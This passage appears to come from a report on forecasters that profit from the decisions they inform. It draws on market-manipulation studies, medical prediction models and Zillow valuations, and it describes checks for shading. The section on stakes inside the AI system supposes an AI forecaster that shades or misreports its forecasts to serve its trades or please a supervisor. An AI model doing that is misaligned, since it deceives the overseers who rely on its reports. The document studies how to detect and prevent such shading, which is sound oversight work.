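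## Handling a forecaster that profits from the decision

Scoring a forecaster on accuracy usually shifts its forecast a few points away from the truth. A *stake* is anything the forecaster gains from a decision or outcome apart from its score, and it can shift the forecast much further. For example, if the company that runs the supervisor's AI also bets on bank shares, it could earn more from one rescue than from years of selling forecasts.

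Some companies that sell AI forecasts also trade on them. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Another company reports beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that balances shares it owns against shares it has sold short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, so it gains if the price falls. Both companies also answer customers' questions, and there is no sign that either has biased an answer to suit its trades. Trading can make a forecaster more careful, because it loses money when it is wrong, but this incentive weakens when a customer's decision can move the price.

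### Selling shares without knowing anything

Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, show how a trader with no information can profit by misleading a company's board. Suppose a company is considering a project with a 70% chance of being good. The company's shares will be worth 100 if it goes ahead and the project is good, 60 if it goes ahead and the project is bad, and 80 if the board cancels the project. Going ahead gives an average share value of 88, so the board will go ahead unless it learns something new.

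Investors think there is a two-in-three chance that a hedge fund knows whether the project is good. If it does, the board can learn from the fund's trades and avoid a bad project, which raises the average value of the shares to 94. If it doesn't, the average stays at 88. The shares therefore trade at 92.

The fund knows nothing about the project. It sells some shares short at 92 while other people's buying hides the sale, then sells more shares openly. The board sees the price fall and concludes that the fund has probably found a problem. The board cancels the project, the shares end up at 80, and the fund makes 12 on each share it sold at 92. If the project was good, the company has lost 20 a share in value.

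The fund made 4 by selling shares at 92 when they were worth only 88 on average. The price was higher because it included the value of advice that the fund knew it couldn't give. The other 8 of its profit came from the damage done by the cancellation.

Cancelling after a sale is rational for the board, even if it knows that the fund always sells when it has no information. The sale still lowers the chance that the project is good to 44%, so going ahead would be worth 77.5 on average, less than the 80 from cancelling. If investors also know that the fund does this, they will pay only about 89 for the shares at the start, but the fund still profits.

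The trick often fails because other traders notice the first sale. In Goldstein and Guembel's model this happens two-thirds of the time, and the price then drops at once and the fund gains nothing. The trick also requires a trader who is sometimes informed. One who never is would occasionally sell just as an informed trader was buying, and would lose money overall. Manipulation is most likely when the project is only slightly worthwhile on average, its result is very uncertain and traders often know more than the board.

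#### Why buying does not work

Now suppose the project has only a 30% chance of being good, so the board will cancel it unless somebody changes its mind. By the same reasoning as before, the shares trade at 84. The fund, which again doesn't know whether the project is good, buys at 84 and keeps buying until the board takes the rising price as a sign that it is and goes ahead. The shares are then worth 72 on average, and the fund loses 12 on each.

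Misleading the board into wrongly cancelling or approving a project lowers the company's value. A short seller can profit from that drop, but someone who bought shares loses money.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

Conversely, a trader who does know that a project is bad can lose money by acting on that knowledge. Suppose investors doubt the project but expect the board to go ahead, so the shares trade at 75. The trader knows the shares will fall to 60 if it does. Selling short would earn 15 a share if the board ignored the sale. But if the sale persuades the board to cancel, the shares rise to 80 and the trader loses 5 a share. The trader may therefore do better not to sell, even though the company then wastes money on the project.

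*Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2015) models a manager who learns from trading and can expand or cut back. Selling on bad news leads the manager to fix the problem, which shrinks the seller's profit. Buying on good news leads the manager to expand, which increases the buyer's profit. Suppose the company is worth 10 more in good conditions than in bad ones, the right decision adds another 3, and an informed trader is present half the time. A trading cost of about 2.1 a share then stops the trader from selling on bad news, but the trader keeps buying on good news until the cost reaches 3.3.

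The manager can't fully correct for this, because a trader who keeps quiet looks the same as one who isn't there. In the same example, the manager starts with a 50% belief that conditions are good. That belief rises to 67% on average when the trader has good news, but falls only to 44% when the news is bad.

Edmans and colleagues give two cases in which short sellers lost money this way. Coca-Cola's shares fell about 10% over two days in November 2000 after news that it might buy Quaker Oats. The board dropped the plan, and the shares rose 8% the next day. Hewlett-Packard's shares fell 19% when it announced in 2001 that it would buy Compaq, then rose 17% when a founder's son publicly opposed the deal. These cases show why a trader might choose not to trade, but not how often this happens, because there is no record of trades that nobody made.

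### What the supervisor would hear

Both models assume that the decision maker wants to maximize the value of the shares. But a bank supervisor wants to protect depositors, and an unnecessary rescue can enrich shareholders at the taxpayer's expense. In the earlier example, a rescue added 20 to the value of a bank's shares. For a bank, the danger therefore isn't limited to short sellers, because a company that had quietly bought shares could profit from a false alarm.

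The table shows which way a company that runs an AI forecaster would want to distort the risk of failure.

| Company's position | Report to a supervisor who might rescue the bank | Report to a supervisor who might close it at shareholders' expense | Report to depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the bank's shares | Too high | Too low | Too low |
| Has sold the shares short | Too low | Too high | Too high |

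A short seller would hide a bank's weakness from a supervisor who might rescue it, but publicise that weakness to depositors who might start a run. Similarly, Edmans and colleagues argue that traders have a reason to keep quiet about bad news when the reaction to it would repair the damage, but not when the reaction would make things worse.

An AI forecaster can also distort a decision more cheaply than a trader can. The hedge fund had to sell shares to send its message, and the price moved against it as it sold. The forecaster's owner can take its position first and then only has to report a number. If the forecaster finds bad news, it can hide it by reporting the usual risk for a bank of that size, as if its research had found nothing. The supervisor would notice if it stayed silent instead.

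### How well manipulation works in practice

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether false trades have lasting effects. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet on events with a currency that, at the time, they could convert only into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose to buy enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points, buy enough "no" shares to lower it by five, or do nothing, and then tracked the price.

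The two groups of manipulated markets started ten points apart. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had therefore undone a quarter of the manipulation in the first week and less than half of it in two months. Manipulating each market cost at most about $2, because Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any that would have cost more to move.

Prices recovered faster in some markets than in others:

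| Type of market | Share of the manipulation undone in a week |
|---|---|
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Question not on the forecasting site Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

An outside estimate probably helps because traders can check the price against it, although the difference in the last two rows could fairly easily be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may recover faster for some other reason. Most of the markets were small, with an average of 27 traders. A real-money follow-up on 110 markets gave broadly similar results over about a week, at an average cost of $16 a market.

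Earlier studies mostly found that manipulation failed. In one, a researcher placed large bets at racetracks and then cancelled them, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest the effects of their trades lasted because the trades were small enough to keep prices believable. A supervisor would probably notice if a bank's estimated risk jumped from 10% to 60% overnight, but might not question a move from 17% to 22%, which could be enough to trigger a rescue.

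#### Manipulators who do not care about losing money

In most laboratory experiments, manipulators had to pay for their own trading losses. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed that restraint. Eight traders bet on whether a share would be worth 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Other participants, who stood in for policy makers, watched the market and divided their money between the two outcomes.

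In one version, a manipulator joined the market in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulator knew the right answer, held a third of all the cash, and was paid only for the money the observers put on the wrong outcome. The traders and observers knew that a manipulator might be present but not in which rounds.

Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 in one version and 0.59 in another, where traders had more cash. With manipulators it was 0.02, so the average price was useless as a guide. Observers with no previous experience still followed the price. Offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted remained informative, so a careful observer could still have learned something from the market.

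Each version used only one group of eight traders, and Deck and colleagues deliberately gave the manipulator every advantage. But an AI that prefers one outcome could be more like this manipulator than like a hedge fund, because it may lose nothing by giving a false answer.

Suspicion alone can also do harm. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When they suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating the market. A bank supervisor that learns its forecaster's owner trades bank shares may therefore ignore even accurate warnings.

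### Limiting short sales

Goldstein and Guembel suggest making short selling moderately expensive, which can work because a trader with real bad news usually expects a larger profit than one who is bluffing. In the first example, suppose the board cancels the project after three in four short sales. A bluffing fund makes 12 a share if the board cancels and 4 on average if it doesn't, for an expected profit of 10. A fund that knows the project is bad makes 12 if the board cancels and 32 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of 17. A fee of 13 a share would deter the bluffing fund but still leave the informed fund an expected profit of 4.

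A regulator would have to know roughly what these profits are. At a fee of 18, nobody would sell and the board would go ahead with every bad project. This is more worrying because, in Edmans and colleagues' model, traders already have too little reason to sell on bad news. A fee that prevents false alarms can easily discourage them further.

This trade-off is much less severe for an AI forecaster. The supervisor gets the forecaster's information from the report, so it loses little if the forecaster's owner can't sell shares. The owner might charge more for forecasts to make up for lost trading profits, but the supervisor can pay the higher price. But a limit on short sales still lets the owner buy shares and then exaggerate the risk to bring about a rescue.

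Goldstein and Guembel also suggest that a company could commit to going ahead with a project after moderate selling of its shares and cancelling only after heavy selling. A bluffing trader would then risk holding a short position when the project goes ahead. This doesn't work for an AI that reports directly to the supervisor, because selling more shares exposes a trader to larger losses, while a forecaster can report 60% as easily as 25%.

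### Disclosing and banning positions

Disclosure helps most when it reveals which way a forecaster would like to push the decision. Deck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some traders earned a bonus for high prices. The other traders knew this and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed. Likewise, if a supervisor knew that its forecaster's owner held shares in a bank, it could treat a surprisingly high forecast with caution. But it would not know how far to adjust the forecast down, and might adjust it too far.

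A simpler option is a trading ban on forecasters who profit from the decision. The ban matters most for people who can also influence the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) shows this with a model of two people who trade in turn and then vote, in a market that pays out according to their votes. If the second person is likely to trade, the first sets a price that lets both of them profit by voting the same way, and that price reveals little about what the first person knows. In one example, the first person thinks there is a 75% chance that the second privately favours "yes". The first person's price is then an honest estimate only if the second is at least 95% likely to stay out of the market.

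An AI company could be in a similar position if it forecast bank failures for a supervisor and also told large depositors where to keep their money. Its advice could help cause the failures it had predicted, and it could bet on them beforehand.

Regulators already worry about people who bet on events they control or have inside information about. In September 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority described prediction markets as "rife with insider trading". *Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Hanke and Koppl, 2026) argues that when powerful people can both bet on an event and influence it, other traders spend less effort on finding the truth and more on guessing what those people will do. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure this effect.

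A supervisor can write a ban on financial positions into its contract with the company that supplies the forecasts. The ban should cover the bank's shares and bonds, whether held long or short, and any bets on its failure. It should also cover positions in rival banks, which might gain customers if the bank failed. The ban should start before the supervisor asks its question and last until the decision is public.

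The forecasting company can profit from the supervisor's questions without distorting any forecast. If the supervisor suddenly starts asking about one small bank every morning, the company can guess that the bank is in trouble and sell the bank's shares. The supervisor can prevent this by asking about all its banks on the same schedule, which costs little at $8 a forecast, or by running the system on its own computers. The second option also stops the company from adjusting individual answers to suit its trades.

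A ban on the company's own positions would still miss some of its interests. Hedge funds are keen customers for AI forecasts, and a company that depends on them may want to please them. A supervisor can ask who the company's largest customers are, but it can't easily find out what each of them owns.

### Using many traders or many forecasters

More traders make manipulation harder to sustain, because each has a reason to bet against a false price. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows in a model that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. If other traders don't know which way the manipulator wants to push the price, they can make more money by researching the truth and correcting the price, so more of them do the research.

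Having more traders can also make bad news more likely to come out. A small trader who knows a project is bad can sell without expecting the sale to change the board's mind. Edmans and colleagues think their result would hold with several traders as long as each was large enough to affect the decision, so three big hedge funds might still avoid selling on bad news.

A private AI forecast has none of these benefits. The supervisor can ask several forecasters instead, but if they all rely on the same market prices, a trader who wants a false alarm could make all their forecasts worrying by pushing down a bank's share price. The supervisor might not realise that the forecasts all reflect one trade.

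Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations show what could happen if the traders themselves are systems of this kind. Simulated traders that kept their own opinions reversed about 40% of a false price move, while those that took the market price as their own estimate reversed none of it.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) finds that even honest AI trading can make prices less useful for discovering new facts. An investor with a powerful AI can work out more from public records, so a private tip, such as news of a supplier's unexpectedly strong orders, changes the forecast less. The investor then trades less on the tip, and less of that information reaches the price. In one simulated market, the precision with which prices revealed new private information fell by about 16% after advanced AI arrived and investors retrained their systems. Some of the fall came from investors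 who had kept their old AI but retrained it on the new prices.

The same prices become more useful to people who can't analyse public records well, because better-equipped investors reveal some of their analysis when they trade. In another simulation, as advanced AI spread, the benefit of seeing the price rose by 12% for a weak forecaster and fell by 7% for a strong one. Shimao's simulations suggest that weaker forecasting systems will have more reason to rely on prices. That reliance would also make them easier to mislead, though the simulations don't include manipulators.

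A supervisor could try to filter out false price moves by waiting. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares two jumps in the price of bets on Donald Trump winning the 2024 US election. After the June debate, the price rose by 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only two points above where it started. After the assassination attempt in July, it rose by almost the same amount and stayed there. An AI that read the price straight after the debate would have picked up a mostly temporary rise.

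Waiting a few hours would have helped in that case, but most of the price change from Rasooly and Rozzi's small false trades remained after a week. Running the forecaster with and without market prices and comparing the answers is a safer check.

### Paying the forecaster to cancel its stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes paying experts in a way that cancels out what they gain from a decision. In the paper's example, a mayor planning a ceremony asks a weather forecaster how likely rain is. If the chance is high enough, the mayor will hire a banquet hall instead of using the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small reward if the mayor hires it.

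Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the forecast is 40% or more, the true chance of rain is 30%, and the reward is worth 0.1 on the same scale as the Brier loss. An honest report of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 40% raises the expected loss to 0.22 but earns the reward, so the forecaster gains 0.09 overall. If the mayor promises to pay 0.1 whenever the ceremony is in the park, the forecaster receives 0.1 either way and does best by reporting 30%.

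The forecaster doesn't have to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as she can check the decision afterwards. The mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision, but Boutilier shows that a slight error causes only limited distortion. Under the Brier loss, a misreport of d raises the forecaster's expected loss by d², so an error of 0.01 in the mayor's estimate of the stake could make a misreport of up to ten percentage points worthwhile. If the mayor made the accuracy score count 100 times as much, the limit would fall to one percentage point. The extra weight is needed only near forecasts that could change the decision.

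The method is hard to use for bank rescues. Suppose the forecasting company owns a million shares that would each gain $2 from a rescue. The supervisor would have to pay the company $2 million every time it chose not to rescue the bank. Other companies might then buy bank shares just to qualify for similar payments. It would be much cheaper to require the company to sell its shares before giving a forecast.

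The example also assumes that moving a ceremony doesn't change the weather, whereas a rescue does change a bank's chance of failing. Even if the forecaster's stake in the decision were cancelled, its accuracy score would still give it incentives to shade its forecast. A supervisor could avoid this by asking about something its decision can't affect, such as how many of the bank's loans were overdue last month.

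### Stakes inside the AI system

Even if the company that runs the forecaster owns no shares, its developers may have given the AI a stake of its own. For example, if they train one system both to trade and to answer customers' questions, and reward it for trading profits, it could learn to give answers that help its trades, even if nobody at the company wants it to. A reward for keeping customers could also teach the system to tell a supervisor what the supervisor wants to hear.

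Developers can find a forecaster's stake in the decision by reading its training objective. They can then remove the stake by deleting the reward and retraining the system, without using Boutilier's payments. Retraining from an earlier version is safer than continuing with the existing one, because the existing one may keep the rewarded behavior even after the reward is removed. If the training objective is private, the supervisor should ask for a written description of it and the right to have an independent auditor check that description.

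A preference that a system picks up by accident is harder to deal with. A language model trained on human writing and on people's approval might come to favour cautious decisions, dislike bank closures or prefer outcomes that make its earlier forecasts look good. That preference would not appear in the code, and the developers might not know it existed. A ban on trading would not affect it. Boutilier's payments would fail too, because nobody would know how large the stake was, or even which decision the system preferred. An AI also may not value payment.

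Even a very slight preference for sending examiners could outweigh the scoring penalty for misreporting. Suppose the supervisor sends examiners to any bank that the forecaster gives at least a 20% chance of having hidden losses, and the forecaster believes the chance is 17%. Reporting 20% would add only 0.0009 to its expected Brier loss, and outside training the system might not be scored at all.

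Even without knowing what the system prefers, the supervisor can limit the damage by using forecasts to trigger examinations instead of rescues. Random visits to banks with low forecast risk are also useful, since a system that prefers to prevent a rescue would report a low risk. A second forecaster from a different company may help, although models trained on similar text and human feedback could share the same preference.

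## Checking a forecaster in use for shading

A trading ban or an audit of the training objective won't reveal a preference that nobody knows the forecaster has. The operator can look for signs of such a preference in the forecasts, but checking whether they come true can miss the most harmful behaviour. For example, the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run are *well calibrated* at both 10% and 90%, meaning that runs happen as often as forecast.

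### How an accurate model can harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospitals face this problem when they use a model's predictions to decide whom to treat. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the treatment's side effects. It trains a model on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, and then treats only the new patients the model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it works better on their tumours and would have helped them.

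Suppose half the patients have each type of tumour, with these survival rates:

| Type of tumour | Alive after six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive after six months when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals often judge such a model by its *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because following the model has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was working well.

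Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment helps everyone and the hospital switches from treating everyone to treating only patients with good forecasts. The proof covers models that use a single yes-or-no characteristic. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their results don't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

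A calibration check would at first show the problem, because the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. The paper also proves that a model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not improved their decisions. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients for whom it made no difference.

However, retraining can hide the harm. If the hospital retrains the model on its new patients, the model will forecast 20% survival for those with fast-growing tumours. Doctors will continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% will survive. The forecast is then self-consistent and well calibrated, even though patients are still dying for lack of treatment.

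The opposite mistake is to reject a useful forecaster because it looks inaccurate, as the readmission forecasts did because they helped patients. If a supervisor's rescues of banks that were forecast to fail lower the forecaster's AUC, abandoning the forecaster would mean giving up forecasts that help save banks.

### House valuations that influence sale prices

The American property website Zillow publishes an automated valuation, called a Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. It measures the accuracy of Zestimates by comparing them with sale prices, but buyers and sellers can see the Zestimate before they agree on a price.

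Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, measured how errors in Zillow's home valuations, called Zestimates, affected sale prices. They used data on more than 750,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. When Zillow updated its algorithm, it also recalculated past valuations, which showed which homes it had probably overvalued or undervalued while they were for sale. They matched homes that had similar features and similar revised valuations. The original Zestimates were 7.1% too high on average in one group and 7.1% too low in the other, and the groups' sale prices differed by 2.22%. About 15% of an error in the Zestimate therefore passed into the sale price. The figure was about 50% for the smallest homes and 10% for the largest.

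This influence makes Zestimates look more accurate than they are. If Zillow overvalues a home by $10,000 and the sale price rises by $1,500 as a result, the recorded error is $8,500. In Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model, people rely more on the valuations when they see the smaller recorded error, which reduces the error further. Eventually sale prices match the valuations exactly, and neither reflects what buyers would otherwise have paid.

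Other evidence suggests that real markets don't go that far. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) also used algorithm updates to study 38,491 listings in the same three cities. A 1% higher Zestimate raised the asking price by 0.73% and, for a given asking price, raised the sale price by 0.08%. Errors faded in the paper's simulations because each step passed on only part of the error and each Zestimate averages the prices of many similar homes. Local price disturbances at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic also disappeared within a few months.

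The two studies disagree about the size of the influence. Malik and Manzoor's results imply that a 1% higher Zestimate raises the asking price by only about 0.1%. The influence also isn't necessarily harmful. NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate* reports that the valuations increase sellers' profits by 4.36%, mainly by reducing sellers' uncertainty about what their homes are worth.

### Comparing published forecasts with outcomes

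The simplest check is to group similar published forecasts and compare the average forecast with how often the event happened. In the earlier example of a forecaster trying to improve its Brier loss, it reported a risk of 23.3% when the true risk was 28.7%. The number of resolved forecasts needed to find such a gap is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q(1 − q) / (q − p)²,

where p is the reported risk and q is the true risk. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With these figures, n is about 560.

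A supervisor with 40 banks would need 14 years to collect that many forecasts, even if every bank got a forecast of 23.3% every year. Banks also tend to fail together, and a correlation of only 0.05 between the outcomes of any two banks in the same year would raise the number of forecasts needed to about 1,700. Comparing the forecaster's Brier loss with that of a perfectly accurate rival would require about 2,250 independent forecasts.

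Larger errors are much easier to find. When people reacted strongly to the forecast, the forecaster scored best by reporting 0%, although the true risk was 18%. A single failure proves that a forecast of 0% was wrong, and the chance of at least one failure in nine such forecasts is over 80%.

Errors can also cancel out. A forecaster might understate the risk for banks whose depositors react to its forecasts and overstate it for banks that the supervisor might rescue. The operator should therefore check these groups separately. Even then, a gap between forecasts and outcomes doesn't show why the forecasts are wrong, and the check can't detect a forecaster that steers the outcome by choosing between two self-consistent forecasts.

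### Withholding some forecasts at random

An operator can use random hiding, described earlier as a training method, to measure the effect of publishing forecasts. The operator withholds a random selection of forecasts from everyone who might act on them, then compares the outcomes with those that follow published forecasts. Suppose 20% of towns have a bank run when the newspaper publishes no forecast, and 90% do when it publishes a forecast of 90%. If it publishes that forecast in ten towns and nothing in ten others, about nine of the first group and two of the second will have a run. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The operator should make the random choice after the forecaster has answered, so that the forecaster can't treat the two groups differently.

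For example, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of medical trials, describes one with 15,965 patients in which an AI estimated the risk of death from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors received its reports and warnings only for a randomly chosen group of patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference came mainly from patients the AI had rated high-risk.

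Withholding warnings from one group can also show that acting on them achieves little. In a trial with 2,208 adults, alerts about kidney injury led doctors to diagnose and treat it more often, but patients did no better (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*). A bank supervisor might similarly find that forecasts lead to more examinations but no fewer failures.

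If the same doctors treat both groups, what they learn from the warnings may change how they treat the other patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomly choosing which doctors have access to the model. A large supervisor could do the same with its examination teams. Comparing results before and after the forecaster was introduced is less reliable, because interest rates and other policies may have changed too.

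The operator must also decide how many forecasts to withhold. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) study this in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, for medical risk scores that need regular retraining. Withholding the score from more patients improves its next version but leaves those patients without its guidance. They prove that, with a well-chosen group size, the total harm grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger has about 100 times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person. Withholding is therefore better suited to a national health service than to a supervisor with 40 banks.

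A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the forecaster is steering. In an earlier example, a bank's risk was 30% without publication and the only accurate published forecast was 50%, so even an honest forecast would raise the risk. To show steering, the operator would need evidence that more than one forecast would have been accurate and that the forecaster kept choosing the ones that served the same interest.

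### Changing the stated reader or use

The operator can also ask the same question twice, changing only what it tells the forecaster about who will read the answer or how they will use it. This gives results within hours, but an honest forecast of a bank's failure may also change, as in the example with 30% and 50%, because what readers do with the forecast can affect whether the bank fails. A better question is what share of a bank's loans were overdue last month, since the answer can't affect that. The supervisor already knows this figure but can withhold it from the forecaster.

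The supervisor could say in one version of the question that any answer above 10% will trigger a rescue, in another that the threshold is 15%, and in a third that the answer will only be filed. If the answers tend to land just above whichever threshold the supervisor mentions, that is strong evidence of steering.

Repeated answers to the same question vary, so the operator needs to ask about many banks or many past dates. If the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of six points, about 70 questions are enough to detect an average shift of two points. At $8 a forecast, asking two versions of each question would cost about $1,100.

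Small changes in wording can also shift answers for reasons unrelated to how the answers will be used. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) added one sentence of background to invented scenarios, for example that a company's founder had ten years' experience or none. Switching from an unfavourable sentence to a favourable one raised GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. The operator should therefore also test how much the forecast moves after an irrelevant change of similar length.

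Cho and Koshiyama also changed whether a scenario was about "a person", "you" or "your friend", which moved the measured bias by less than two points in the two models they tested. This suggests the models were not just trying to please the user. The experiment doesn't test for shading, because nobody was going to act on the answers.

### Comparing related answers and outside forecasts

Some errors can be detected before any outcomes are known. A bank can't be more likely to fail by June than by December, and its chances of failing and surviving must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) proposes two ways to measure violations of such rules. One is based on *arbitrage*, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a forecaster gives a bank a 40% chance of failing and a 70% chance of surviving, somebody could sell it a bet on each outcome for a total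 of $1.10 and pay out only $1 either way. The other tests whether random noise could explain the inconsistency.

Consistency checks are good at catching careless errors but poor at catching deliberate shading. A forecaster that shades the bank's chance of failure to 23.3% can pass by giving it a 76.7% chance of surviving. When people react to the forecasts, the operator also has to describe the same readers in each question, because otherwise honest answers might not add up to 100%.

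An outside forecaster can reveal consistent shading. The operator could show it the published forecast of 23.3%, ask how likely the bank now is to fail, and keep the answer sealed until the outcome is known. The outsider's answer can't affect the outcome, so it gains nothing by shading. An accurate outsider would report 28.7%, which would reveal the gap immediately. If the outsider is less accurate, a gap might reflect only its own error, and if it relies on the published forecast, it might just copy it.

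### Telling shading from bias and faulty tests

Many forecasting errors are unrelated to the forecaster's influence on decisions. Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 language models on 60 scenarios. They asked each model separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, then added the two answers and subtracted 100. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, which they describe as optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. When the scenario stated the true probability, all the models repeated it correctly.

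These scores are weaker evidence of optimism than the paper suggests. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 75% and failure 35% or success 35% and failure 75%. A positive score could therefore mean only that the model gives high probabilities to whatever it is asked about. Cho and Koshiyama also compare each average answer with 50%, but this identifies optimism only if the correct average is 50%.

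Whatever the scores measure, much of the bias seems to come from *post-training*, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models tested and raised those of all four Llama models. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism removed only about a third of its bias. Developers have since released newer models, so an operator should measure its own forecaster rather than rely on these figures.

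Faulty tests can make a forecaster look better than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways answers leak into tests on past events. Suppose a tester asks a forecaster in December 2026, "Will this bank fail before 2030?" The tester can know the answer only if the bank has already failed, so the forecaster can safely say yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

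Restricting a model's web search to old pages doesn't fully prevent later information from leaking into a test. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results still featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Models may also know about events after their official cutoff dates, or find human forecasts of the same question and copy them. A forecaster that benefits from such leaks in testing will do worse in live use, and an operator could mistake the decline for shading.

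Comparing three sets of forecasts helps to separate these causes:

| Cause of error | Tests on past events | Live forecasts that the forecaster knows nobody will read | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bias | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Leaked answers | Look accurate | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Shading for a better score | Accurate | Accurate | Wrong, but the outcome becomes more predictable |
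| Steering between self-consistent forecasts | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate, but outcomes differ from those in the withheld group |

A real forecaster may have several of these faults at once. For example, a biased one might also shade, so the operator should look at how much the error changes from one set to the next.

### When outcomes are rare, slow or impossible to observe

Most banks have a small chance of failing in any year. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.4% for banks whose true risk is 0.9%. A supervisor with 40 banks would need more than 40 years to detect this from failures alone. The supervisor can learn faster by also asking for forecasts of more common events, such as large deposit withdrawals. However, the forecaster might shade its forecasts of failure but not those of withdrawals.

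The forecaster's own later predictions can provide evidence of influence sooner than outcomes can. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding random noise to the forecasts and checking whether it affects the system's next predictions. A supervisor could do this with a published daily risk figure, without waiting for any bank to fail. If tomorrow's forecast depends on today's noise, the published figures are affecting the information the forecaster uses. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that more noise makes the influence easier to measure but the published predictions worse. The method also doesn't show whether the forecaster is exploiting its influence.

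Withholding a forecast would sometimes be unethical. If a forecast leads to a rescue that cuts a bank's risk of failure from 40% to 5%, the supervisor would need to release forecasts for about 20 banks and withhold them for another 20 to confirm the effect reliably. About seven banks would fail because their forecasts were withheld.

Doctors have the same problem with patients in a coma. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old man who remains unconscious after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery at best, so they and his family decide to withdraw life support. If the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that even if such a patient would have died anyway, acting on the prediction changes how he dies, so his death still can't confirm the prediction.

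Researchers can learn something from patients whose doctors continued treatment for other reasons. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, excluding anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. Every patient with two or more bad test results within 14 days had a poor outcome a year later. But the doctors had seen the results, which could have affected later care. The test results of 39 excluded patients resembled those of patients who did badly, though this can't show that none of the 39 would have recovered. A supervisor could similarly study banks that it left alone despite a high forecast, but it may have had good reasons to think those banks were safer.

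Old decisions also need rechecking as treatments improve. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that denies patients ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if a model predicts less than a 10% chance of survival. If ECMO later becomes good enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receive it. Deciding at random is easiest to defend in cases close to the threshold, where the decision maker doesn't know which option is better.

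### When the forecaster recognises a test

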